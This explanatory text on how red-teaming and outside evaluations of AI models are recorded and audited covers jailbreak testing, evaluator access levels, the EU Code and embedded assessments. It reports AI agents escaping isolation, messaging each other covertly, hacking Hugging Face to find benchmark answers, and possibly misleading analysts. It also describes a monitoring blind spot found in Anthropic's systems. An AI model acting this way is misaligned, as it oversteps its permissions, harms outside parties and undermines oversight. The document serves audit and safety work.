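OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how these fields look in a public document. According to the card, internal and external testers tried to jailbreak the model, meaning that they looked for prompts that would get past its safeguards. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (regression testing), then ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacking tools. The card therefore covers the method and retesting fields. Running both kinds of test is sensible because regression tests can only catch the return of old flaws.

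The entry for the version and its safeguards should show auditors which kind of account the testers used. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same prompt may get different answers from different accounts. Results from flagged accounts would make the model look safer than it is against a new attacker whom OpenAI hasn't yet noticed.

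OpenAI reports in a separate publication that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also monitors conversations, so an unrefused request isn't necessarily a successful attack. To interpret the figures, an auditor would check how many requests the set contains, how OpenAI chose them, and whether each one is a single message or a longer attempt.

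The choice of test requests can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests from real use and from human red teaming. If testers had collected some of those requests because they worked against Sol, Astra could score better without being more robust against new attacks. Developers can address this by logging where each request came from and which model the tester was attacking at the time.

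The card also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, although Astra attacked far more often in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated security challenges. Both findings can be true, since a general judgement may rest on many tests, but to reconcile the two, an auditor would have to check the individual tests behind that judgement.

System cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later Anthropic added a dated list of corrections. It had labelled some figures "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and given the wrong effort setting for one of Fable's best results. These errors are small, but confusing two configurations with different safeguards could matter a great deal in a table of red-team results. A dated list lets an auditor see which version of a claim the public had when the model came out.

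### How an auditor would check the record

An auditor could begin by following individual findings from discovery to release. For each of the email company's 38 failures, the auditor would open the logged conversation, find the change meant to fix the failure, read the retest, and check that the released build still contained the change. There are few enough findings to check them all without sampling. The auditor should also take each claim in the company's public report and look for the log entries that support it.

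*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This account includes the finding, the fix and a retest figure. An auditor would then examine the cases behind the 99%, particularly whether they included new variants by people trying to beat the classifier, and how many harmless requests the classifier also blocked.

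The second task is to read raw logs, including logs of attempts that the company scored as clean. In the invented exercise, a tester checked each failure that the AI grader flagged, but nobody checked the 3,962 conversations that it passed. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of these at random and finds three in which the assistant had displayed the scammer's link. The best estimate is that the grader missed about 40 failures, more than the company recorded. Even if all 300 were correctly scored, the grader could still have missed nearly 40. At five minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take 25 hours, a small fraction of the 180 working days that the company spent on the exercise.

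The auditor must draw the sample of logs. A company that selects the logs can choose flattering ones, and even an honest employee may prefer conversations that are easy to follow. If some failures would be much more serious than others, the auditor can sample more of the attempts most likely to contain the serious ones.

An auditor can repeat a test to check whether the record is complete enough to reproduce the result. The auditor needs the same build, instructions, filters and grader, so the company must archive old builds instead of overwriting them. The model's answers vary, so the auditor should compare success rates rather than expect identical replies. Suppose the company recorded that a prompt worked in six of 20 tries, and the auditor gets two of 20. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time, so the auditor should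 run more repeats before suspecting an error.

Exercises that the developer ran but did not report are the hardest to find, and leaving them out can make an accurate report misleading. If a developer runs three independent exercises on a model, each with an even chance of finding a serious flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find none. The developer could publish only that one without writing anything false.

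The best protection is a register in which the developer numbers each exercise and states its purpose before it starts, so that a missing report leaves a visible gap. Without a register, the auditor has to look for traces of unrecorded exercises in sources such as computing bills, payments to contractors, and bug reports that don't belong to any listed exercise. Access logs may be the most useful. If they showed that the security team's accounts had held 6,000 conversations with build 8, but the record listed only 200 retest attempts, the auditor would want to see the other 5,800.

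Some of that traffic might have a legitimate explanation. Developers run quick checks throughout training, and the European Commission's text allows these "lighter-touch" evaluations to fall short of its full standards of rigour. An auditor therefore needs a rule, agreed in advance, for which tests belong in the register. The auditor also needs access to the company's systems, because documents prepared by the company will cover only the exercises it chose to include.

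## How red teaming by outsiders should be recorded

A record of red teaming by outsiders should cover everything that a record of an internal exercise does, from the version tested to the fixes that followed. It should also show how much of the exercise the developer controlled, by stating who chose and paid the testers, what they could see, how long they had, who set the questions, and who decided what the public could read. A tester with no other connection to the company might still have had only five days, access through a chat window, a list of questions written by the developer's staff, and a contract that let the developer stop publication.

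### Who picks the testers and the questions

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to attack its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In the process that Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI's own staff generally choose the initial areas to test, because they have seen the early results. They then look for testers who suit those areas. For GPT-4, this meant people who knew about natural science and cybersecurity, for example, while for DALL-E 3 it meant people who knew about misinformation and bias in images. The experts can then suggest other areas. OpenAI also chooses which version of the model they test and through which interface, writes the instructions, and usually sets a format for reporting findings. Afterwards it decides which findings break its policies and whether the policies should change.

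This arrangement can find problems that a company hasn't anticipated. Red teamers who tested GPT-4o's voice mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and new tests. But it gives the public weaker evidence than the word "external" suggests, because the developer made most of the decisions. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but acknowledge that testers often have research or business interests of their own, which early access to a model can serve. Testers who hope to be invited back may also be reluctant to embarrass the developer. Ahmad and colleagues' list of details a developer might disclose includes the model versions, the topics, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but not payment or control over publication.

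In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that train the most capable models, described how its members use outsiders and distinguished three purposes. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In robustness testing, they use their own methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the internal team with expertise or additional staff.

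A developer could call any of these a third-party assessment, but a biologist who helps the internal team write better questions hasn't checked any of the company's claims. The Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent employees can do some of the open-ended testing it classifies under robustness. The record should therefore state the purpose of the work and who employs each tester.

### What each form of access lets a tester conclude

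Outsiders who attack the email assistant through the public product face every safeguard that a real attacker would, including account closures, so a successful attack shows that the product fails as sold. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only this kind of access fully represents the product's safety in use, but that the results come after users have the product. A failed attack is hard to interpret because the testers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Limits on the number of messages may also keep their sample small.

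An API, an interface through which software sends prompts to a model, makes it practical for testers to run thousands of attempts. If the developer gives them API access to an unreleased version, their findings can arrive in time to delay the release. However, the findings apply to the version tested, which may change before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of API access as black-box, because testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. The paper warns that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

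With a helpful-only model, testers can separate what a model can do from what it will do. Suppose the released version completes 2 of 100 dangerous tasks. That could mean the model is weak or its safeguards are strong. If the helpful-only version completes 40, testers know that the safeguards account for most of the difference and that anyone who gets past them gains a lot of dangerous capability. Switching individual filters on and off shows how much protection each one provides.

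Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from users. Testers who can read it have a better chance of telling a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. They can also look for signs that the model identified a prompt as a possible test.

A developer's internal documents help outsiders interpret their own results and check the developer's claims. A description of the training data suggests which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, and the operator's standing instructions may explain why it refused a request. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues grade disclosure from minimal to comprehensive. At the minimal end, OpenAI once told METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An outsider given only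 such a statement can report what the developer said, but would need full reports and transcripts to check it.

Testers with deeper, grey-box access may see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. To rule out a one in 10,000 chance that the assistant produces a particular malicious sentence, testers who can only sample its answers would need about 30,000 attempts in which it never appeared. Testers who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance directly, though they would still have to consider other sentences with the same meaning.

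White-box access lets testers examine and alter the model's internal states and retrain it as they choose, which can expose harmful behaviour that prompts miss. Developers can give this access by sharing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or by providing an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

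Outsiders who work on site can study the company as well as the model. They can see whether staff respond to alarms, ask engineers how a safeguard works in practice, and test it on live systems instead of a copy that may be out of date. Their conclusions can therefore cover how the developer uses its own models, which outsiders cannot learn through an API.

Testers may have some of the deeper forms of access without the shallower ones. A visitor with a desk and a company laptop may have no access to the weights, or even to the model in question. The record should list each form of access separately, with the dates on which it began and ended. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels as a shorthand:

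| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities and retraining on the testers' own data | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal states and safety filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

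They read AL1 as the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice permits for outside evaluators, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

### Why a week is much less than a quarter of a month

The 20 business days in the table come from the European Commission's Code. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A test that short would fall short of AL1 even if the evaluators' access was otherwise good.

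Suppose a flaw in the email assistant would take a team 20 working days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. The probability of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/20), or 22% after five days and 63% after 20. If there was a 50% chance that the flaw existed before testing, finding nothing in five days would lower that to 44%, and finding nothing in 20 days would lower it to 27%.

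Preparation time widens the gap between short and long tests. If the team needs four days to learn the interface and adapt its tools, a five-day test leaves one day for attacks and finds the flaw only 5% of the time, while a 20-day test finds it 55% of the time. The record should therefore show how many days the testers had access and how many they spent attacking. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since seeing word probabilities reduces the number of samples needed, but testers also need time to use it.

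### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires a developer that signs it to have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model evaluation, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential commercial information if they will see any. None of these qualifications is financial. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

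One of the two exemptions allows a developer to do without outsiders if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the Code or have gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. Developers therefore don't have to repeat expensive tests on minor variants. But if a change opens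 a route of attack that the benchmarks don't cover, the model could go without outside testing until someone discovers that route. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning of both where available. The similarly-safe exemption also applies to this measure. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, which makes it harder to quietly favour friendly testers. It may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

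The same measure bans legal or technical retaliation against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. To keep this protection, they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. The procedure can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, which is a long time for users of a dangerous product. Appendix 3.5 does not repeat this limit for testing before release, so the contract matters more there.

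Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports by outside evaluators to the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. The developer must also explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption applies. Measure 7.3 lets the evaluators send their own description of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which is useful because they know best what they asked for and didn't get.

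### Independence, payment and the right to publish

Developers and evaluators disagree about how much outsiders should see by default. To protect trade secrets and security, the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary". The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, calls in its AEF-1 standard for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics under test. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators see the operator's instructions, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant.

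*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. The Forum's concern is reasonable, since outsiders may work for several competing companies and their computers may be less secure than the developer's. But a developer can't always know in advance what information is necessary, because the testers are looking for problems it has missed. A log of requests and refusals, with reasons, would let an auditor judge whether a limit on access protected a real secret.

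Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum set minimum conditions for embedded assessments in 2026. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or rewards that depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum's account left sustainable funding and rules for sharing findings to future work.

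The payment entry should cover fees, free computing credits, and any prospect of further work. Evaluators can also grow close to a company's staff or hope for a job there. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and imposing a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed or one of its rivals. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before taking paid work from institutions they examined. But few people have the skills to evaluate AI, so excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave too few evaluators.

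Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication. Suppose half of 100 assessments are unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable reports. The public would see 75 reports, 50 of them (67%) favourable. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, and suggest that evaluators could still disclose the purpose and dates of a blocked assessment. Readers could then at least count the missing reports. For regular assessments, they recommend stronger terms, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, narrow grounds for redaction, and a statement of whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

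### The two embedded assessments of 2026

An embedded assessment is an evaluation by outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR carried out the first at Anthropic, according to its *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). The second was at OpenAI, after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an independent research organisation, describe the second assessment in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

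| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Spring 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Origin | An Anthropic employee initiated it | OpenAI asked for it after the incident |
| People | One | Three |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents | The agents' behaviour on dates set by OpenAI |
| Access | Substantial access to relevant systems and information, with staff available for questions | Over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, about 1,300 records of their work with full reasoning, and interviews with nine researchers |
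| Publication | A private 26-page report to Anthropic, a short public post, and fuller public findings in May | A public report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and the team at OpenAI reconstructed how the agents had coordinated their attack.

The Anthropic assessment was a pilot in which one person examined only part of the company's defences. Even within METR, only some staff saw the private report, and the version they saw was redacted. METR later published detailed findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that the companies let METR publish that report without their approval, and that it omits some supporting context without marking each omission. They also found no public description of what METR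 could have done if Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness.

The OpenAI report is unusually clear about its limits. OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the team reviewed date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the limits as 7 to 13 July, which shows how easily a summary can confuse the dates assigned with the dates examined. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, so the report is not an assessment of OpenAI's response.

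The team also depended on OpenAI for its data. It could request datasets but could not extract them from OpenAI's systems, and it could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team wrote in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 records chosen by a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. The visit was planned for two days. If it had ended then, the conclusions would have been based on a much narrower sample that the developer had chosen.

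Three people worked on site for six days, which is at most 18 person-days, or about 72 records per person-day. Most of the records were very long, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. Any record of outside testing should name the AI tools the testers used and state how much of the tools' output a person checked.

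METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. It also discloses that its team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators admit this, and readers would not have learned it from a statement that METR was unpaid.

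OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, along with paraphrases of some others. The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted text.

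OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of OpenAI's investigation. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, CrowdStrike's work is closer to confirmation, while the METR team did its own analysis.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised an outside review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour a continuous presence because a developer's internal systems change quickly, and a report on last quarter's monitoring may not describe this quarter's. They also suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere review the findings, because evaluators who stay for years may become less independent of the company.

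### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators get much of their information from employees, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of what employees may tell them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

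OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no more specific reason.

Korbak wrote that the reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate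 interests. All three fear that what the company has said about the dismissals has made former colleagues less willing to speak openly.

These public statements don't show who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. A company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for candour it didn't like. Deciding between these possibilities would require seeing the messages and the rules in force when he sent them.

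The Code's ban on retaliation in Measure 3.5 protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Under another measure, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a developer doesn't retaliate against people who publish information about serious risks or give it to the authorities, but a private conversation with an evaluator may not count as either. Before an embedded assessment begins, the developer and the evaluators could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss, which documents they may share, and who decides doubtful cases. The public record should include those rules and state whether managers sat in on interviews. An auditor could then tell whether an employee stayed silent because of a known restriction, and staff could cite the rules if the company later objected to what they had shared.

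## The gaps a scope statement should reveal

A **scope gap** is anything the testers didn't examine that a reader would need them to examine before relying on the result. The same test can leave a gap for one reader and none for another. If the email company tests its assistant only in English, a law firm in Leeds loses little, but a bank in Montreal learns almost nothing about how the assistant handles the French half of its mail. An auditor can't anticipate every reader, so a scope statement has to describe the test precisely enough for readers to find the gaps that matter to them.

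Most gaps fall into seven kinds. For each, the table gives a sentence that the email company in the invented example could print about its exercise. Two of the sentences add details to the example, namely that the testers could not turn off the input filter and that the company's own engineers use an unfiltered version.

| Kind of gap | Sentence in the email company's report |
|---|---|
| Thing tested | "We attacked builds 7 and 8 in a chat window. The public received build 9, which can search a mailbox and send replies." |
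| Risks chosen | "We did not test whether the assistant leaks other emails, because our test setup had no mailbox." |
| Languages, modalities and users | "Every test email was English text. We tested no images, no speech and no other languages." |
| Attacker | "Our testers wrote attacks by hand for 15 days. We did not test an attacker with automated tools or more time." |
| Testers' access and time | "Our testers could not turn off the input filter, so we do not know what the model does without it." |
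| Setting | "These results do not cover the unfiltered version that our own engineers use." |
| Follow-up | "Seven of the 38 failures have no fix, and we have not retested 11 of the 31 fixes." |

The attacker and the testers have separate rows because their resources can differ widely. A tester with five days and a chat window may be simulating a criminal gang that has a year.

### The models that broke into Hugging Face

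Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Developers also use models internally, including their most capable ones, to write code, run experiments and evaluate other models. People who test only the public product may miss the risks that arise from internal use.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a difficult benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capability, it weakened their refusals and ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The models were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but they got out and, from 10 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting platform, to look for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July.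 OpenAI's staff traced it to their own evaluation four days later, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

A thorough red team of ChatGPT would probably have missed this danger. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of it, and no pre-release test would have covered that model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software can also reduce how often it compromises infrastructure on this benchmark by a factor of more than 100. If the bare model did this in one run out of five, the product would do it in fewer than one run in 500,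 and a tester who made 300 runs of the product would probably see nothing wrong.

That clean result would be accurate for ChatGPT, but a reader would learn very little from it about OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had not extended all of its public safeguards to its internal evaluations, and the monitors that check models' written reasoning for misconduct were not running on these particular evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after learning from the incident what to look for, so the monitors might do worse against a different kind of misbehaviour.

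The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that models in Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems. In August 2026, news reports described a Meta model compromising another company's systems during similar testing.

A developer could expose this gap by listing the settings in which it runs its models, including its own experiments. The list would describe the safeguards and monitoring in each setting and mark the settings that no red team has examined. A research model may never have a system card to hold this list, so the scope statement would have to cover the company's internal models as a group, and the company would have to update it on a schedule that doesn't depend on product launches.

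### What the testers attacked and what they looked for

Version gaps arise because testers need a fixed build, while developers keep changing the system. By the time the testers finish, the developers may have trained a newer model or connected the system to more tools. A version number alone doesn't fully identify what was tested, because the same model can behave differently with different scaffolding, which is the prompts and software that let it use tools or work through a task in steps. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues found in *Audit Cards* (2025) that only some of the 20 evaluation reports they studied described the scaffolding in detail.

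Readers also need to know how many agents the testers ran together. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks were supposed to work independently, but they found ways to leave each other messages. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, with some looking for passwords and others for security flaws. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. Testers who run one agent at a time can't observe any of this, so a report on a product that runs many agents should state the largest number the testers ran at once and whether those agents could communicate.

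Gaps in the choice of risks arise because testers usually work from a list. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Nine developers monitor two to four areas of risk, typically some combination of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most do not explain why they left the others out. Only Anthropic, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) and OpenAI scored above 10% for justifying exclusions, and OpenAI scored highest, at 50%.

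Cohere, a Canadian developer, is unusually open about what its framework excludes. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is a weak reason, because poor evidence about a risk doesn't show that the risk is small. But a reader who worries about those dangers can see that the framework doesn't cover them and look elsewhere for reassurance.

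OpenAI and Meta publish the criteria a risk must meet before they will track it, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of why the excluded risks fail those criteria. One criterion is that the risk must be measurable. This makes practical sense, because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it also means a serious danger can stay off the list just because nobody has built a test for it. A scope statement should therefore separate the risks a developer judged unlikely from those it couldn't measure.

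Testers can also choose the right subject but ask the wrong question about it. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models could hack, but OpenAI learned from the incident that they would hack a company nobody had told them to attack. The checklist in *Audit Cards* asks whether an evaluation measures capabilities (what a model can do) or propensities (what it tends to do). Before the incident, 22% of the benchmark's tasks (198 of 898) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI concluded that agents stuck on apparently impossible problems had turned to increasingly risky methods. Testing how models behave when they cannot succeed would have addressed this danger much more directly than testing how many tasks they can solve.

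### Languages, users and attackers

Testers tend to type their prompts, because that is usually quickest, and to write in languages they speak. An assistant that works in 20 languages and accepts text, images and speech has 60 combinations to test, and a team that only types in English has tested one of them. That one may account for most ordinary use, so a developer could reasonably start there. But attackers can pick whichever combination has the weakest safeguards, as Microsoft's testers did when they put their instructions on an image.

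The best disclosure names the combinations testers covered and estimates what share of real use they represent. According to Staufer and colleagues, the 2024 report on Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, discusses in unusual detail how far its findings transfer between languages.

Missing user groups are harder to spot because a prompt doesn't show who would send it. A tester who plays a healthy adult with a casual question learns little about how a chatbot would respond to someone in acute distress. A scope statement should list the types of users the testers played and any large group of expected users, such as teenagers, they left out.

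The attacker's resources raise a similar problem, because the strongest attackers take the most resources to imitate. For example, anyone relying on the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke needed to know whether the original testers had adapted their attacks to those defences.

Some developers do explain how their testers' efforts compare with an attacker's. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' frameworks on whether they justify the claim that testers try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

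For automated attackers, a scope statement should also include how much computing power they had. Agents that did a very large amount of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident. If a team had capped each agent's reasoning to save money, the same models might have given up without causing harm. "Skilled attackers" is therefore too vague unless the report also specifies their computing power and whether they could revise an attack after it failed.

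### Access, time and follow-up

A contract, a security rule or a release date often limits testers' access and time, and these limits can hide flaws. One flaw METR found during its three weeks inside Anthropic was that a change to a single setting caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify traffic from internal agents, which made monitoring of those agents much less likely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model might have worked for months without finding it.

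The scope statement should therefore connect each limit to the conclusion it weakens. Many readers won't know what follows from "We had access through an API for five days." It would help to add that the testers could not examine how the company monitors its own agents, and that they abandoned two planned attacks for lack of time.

Follow-up gaps arise after testing, when staff move on to the next release, think a repair is adequate, or don't recognise the importance of a warning. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as instances of unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May observations were. Their staff made repairs and resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access.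 OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI had found a problem and made a repair before the worst damage occurred, so a report that listed only the finding and the repair would have looked reassuring. Readers would also have needed to know whether anyone had established the cause or tested the repair against agents trying to get around it. A report should therefore give the retest results, the date of each serious finding, and the name of the person who received the warning.

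Companies can also withhold findings, permanently or temporarily. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged the company to share "far more details". OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. It had reason to wait, because it was still investigating and was working with another company to fix a vulnerability that the models had exploited. A preliminary report can be honest about such gaps by listing the subjects still under investigation and giving a date for publishing the remaining findings.

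Permanent withholding is harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve developers' frameworks for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored 0%. An individual contract may still protect an evaluator, but a reader who has seen only the framework can't tell whether it does. The report should state how many findings the developer removed and why, even if it can't describe the findings.

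### How often reports disclose these gaps

The best evidence on disclosure comes from Staufer and colleagues, who propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card", a standard summary of the context readers need. They reviewed 25 earlier works on auditing and evaluation to decide what the card should contain. They then scored 20 reports on leading models, 13 by developers and seven by outside evaluators, published between October 2023 and February 2025. For each item on the card, a report scored 0 if it gave no information, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it was comprehensive.

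| Information | Reports that gave any, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Ways to send feedback or corrections | 9 |
| Access and resources | 7 |
| Review of the work | 6 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Changes that would make the evaluation obsolete | 0 |

Ten of the 18 reports covered their limitations only minimally, so the first row doesn't show that most reports already have a decent scope statement. Most discussions were general and didn't connect a limitation to a particular choice of method. OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, acknowledged limits on what the testers could evaluate, such as classified information, but not substantial limits in the procedures they used.

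No report earned the top score for access and resources, for assumptions, or for selection and conflicts of interest. Outside evaluators disclosed little more than developers did. Only three of their seven reports included any information on access and resources, compared with four of the developers' 13. None of the seven described how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. The three reports that covered any of this came from developers, and they mostly described the terms for people whose performance was compared with the model's, which is much less useful than knowing who paid the evaluators.

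Researchers broadly agree that at least some of this information matters. Of the 25 earlier works, 23 made the reporting of assumptions a central argument. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts but excluded two from the analysis because those conversations were off the record. One interviewee, who develops evaluations at an AI company, attributed the omissions partly to lack of time and partly to a belief that the technical details need no explanation. Two others said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so people who rely on the result may never learn of a gap described on page 90.

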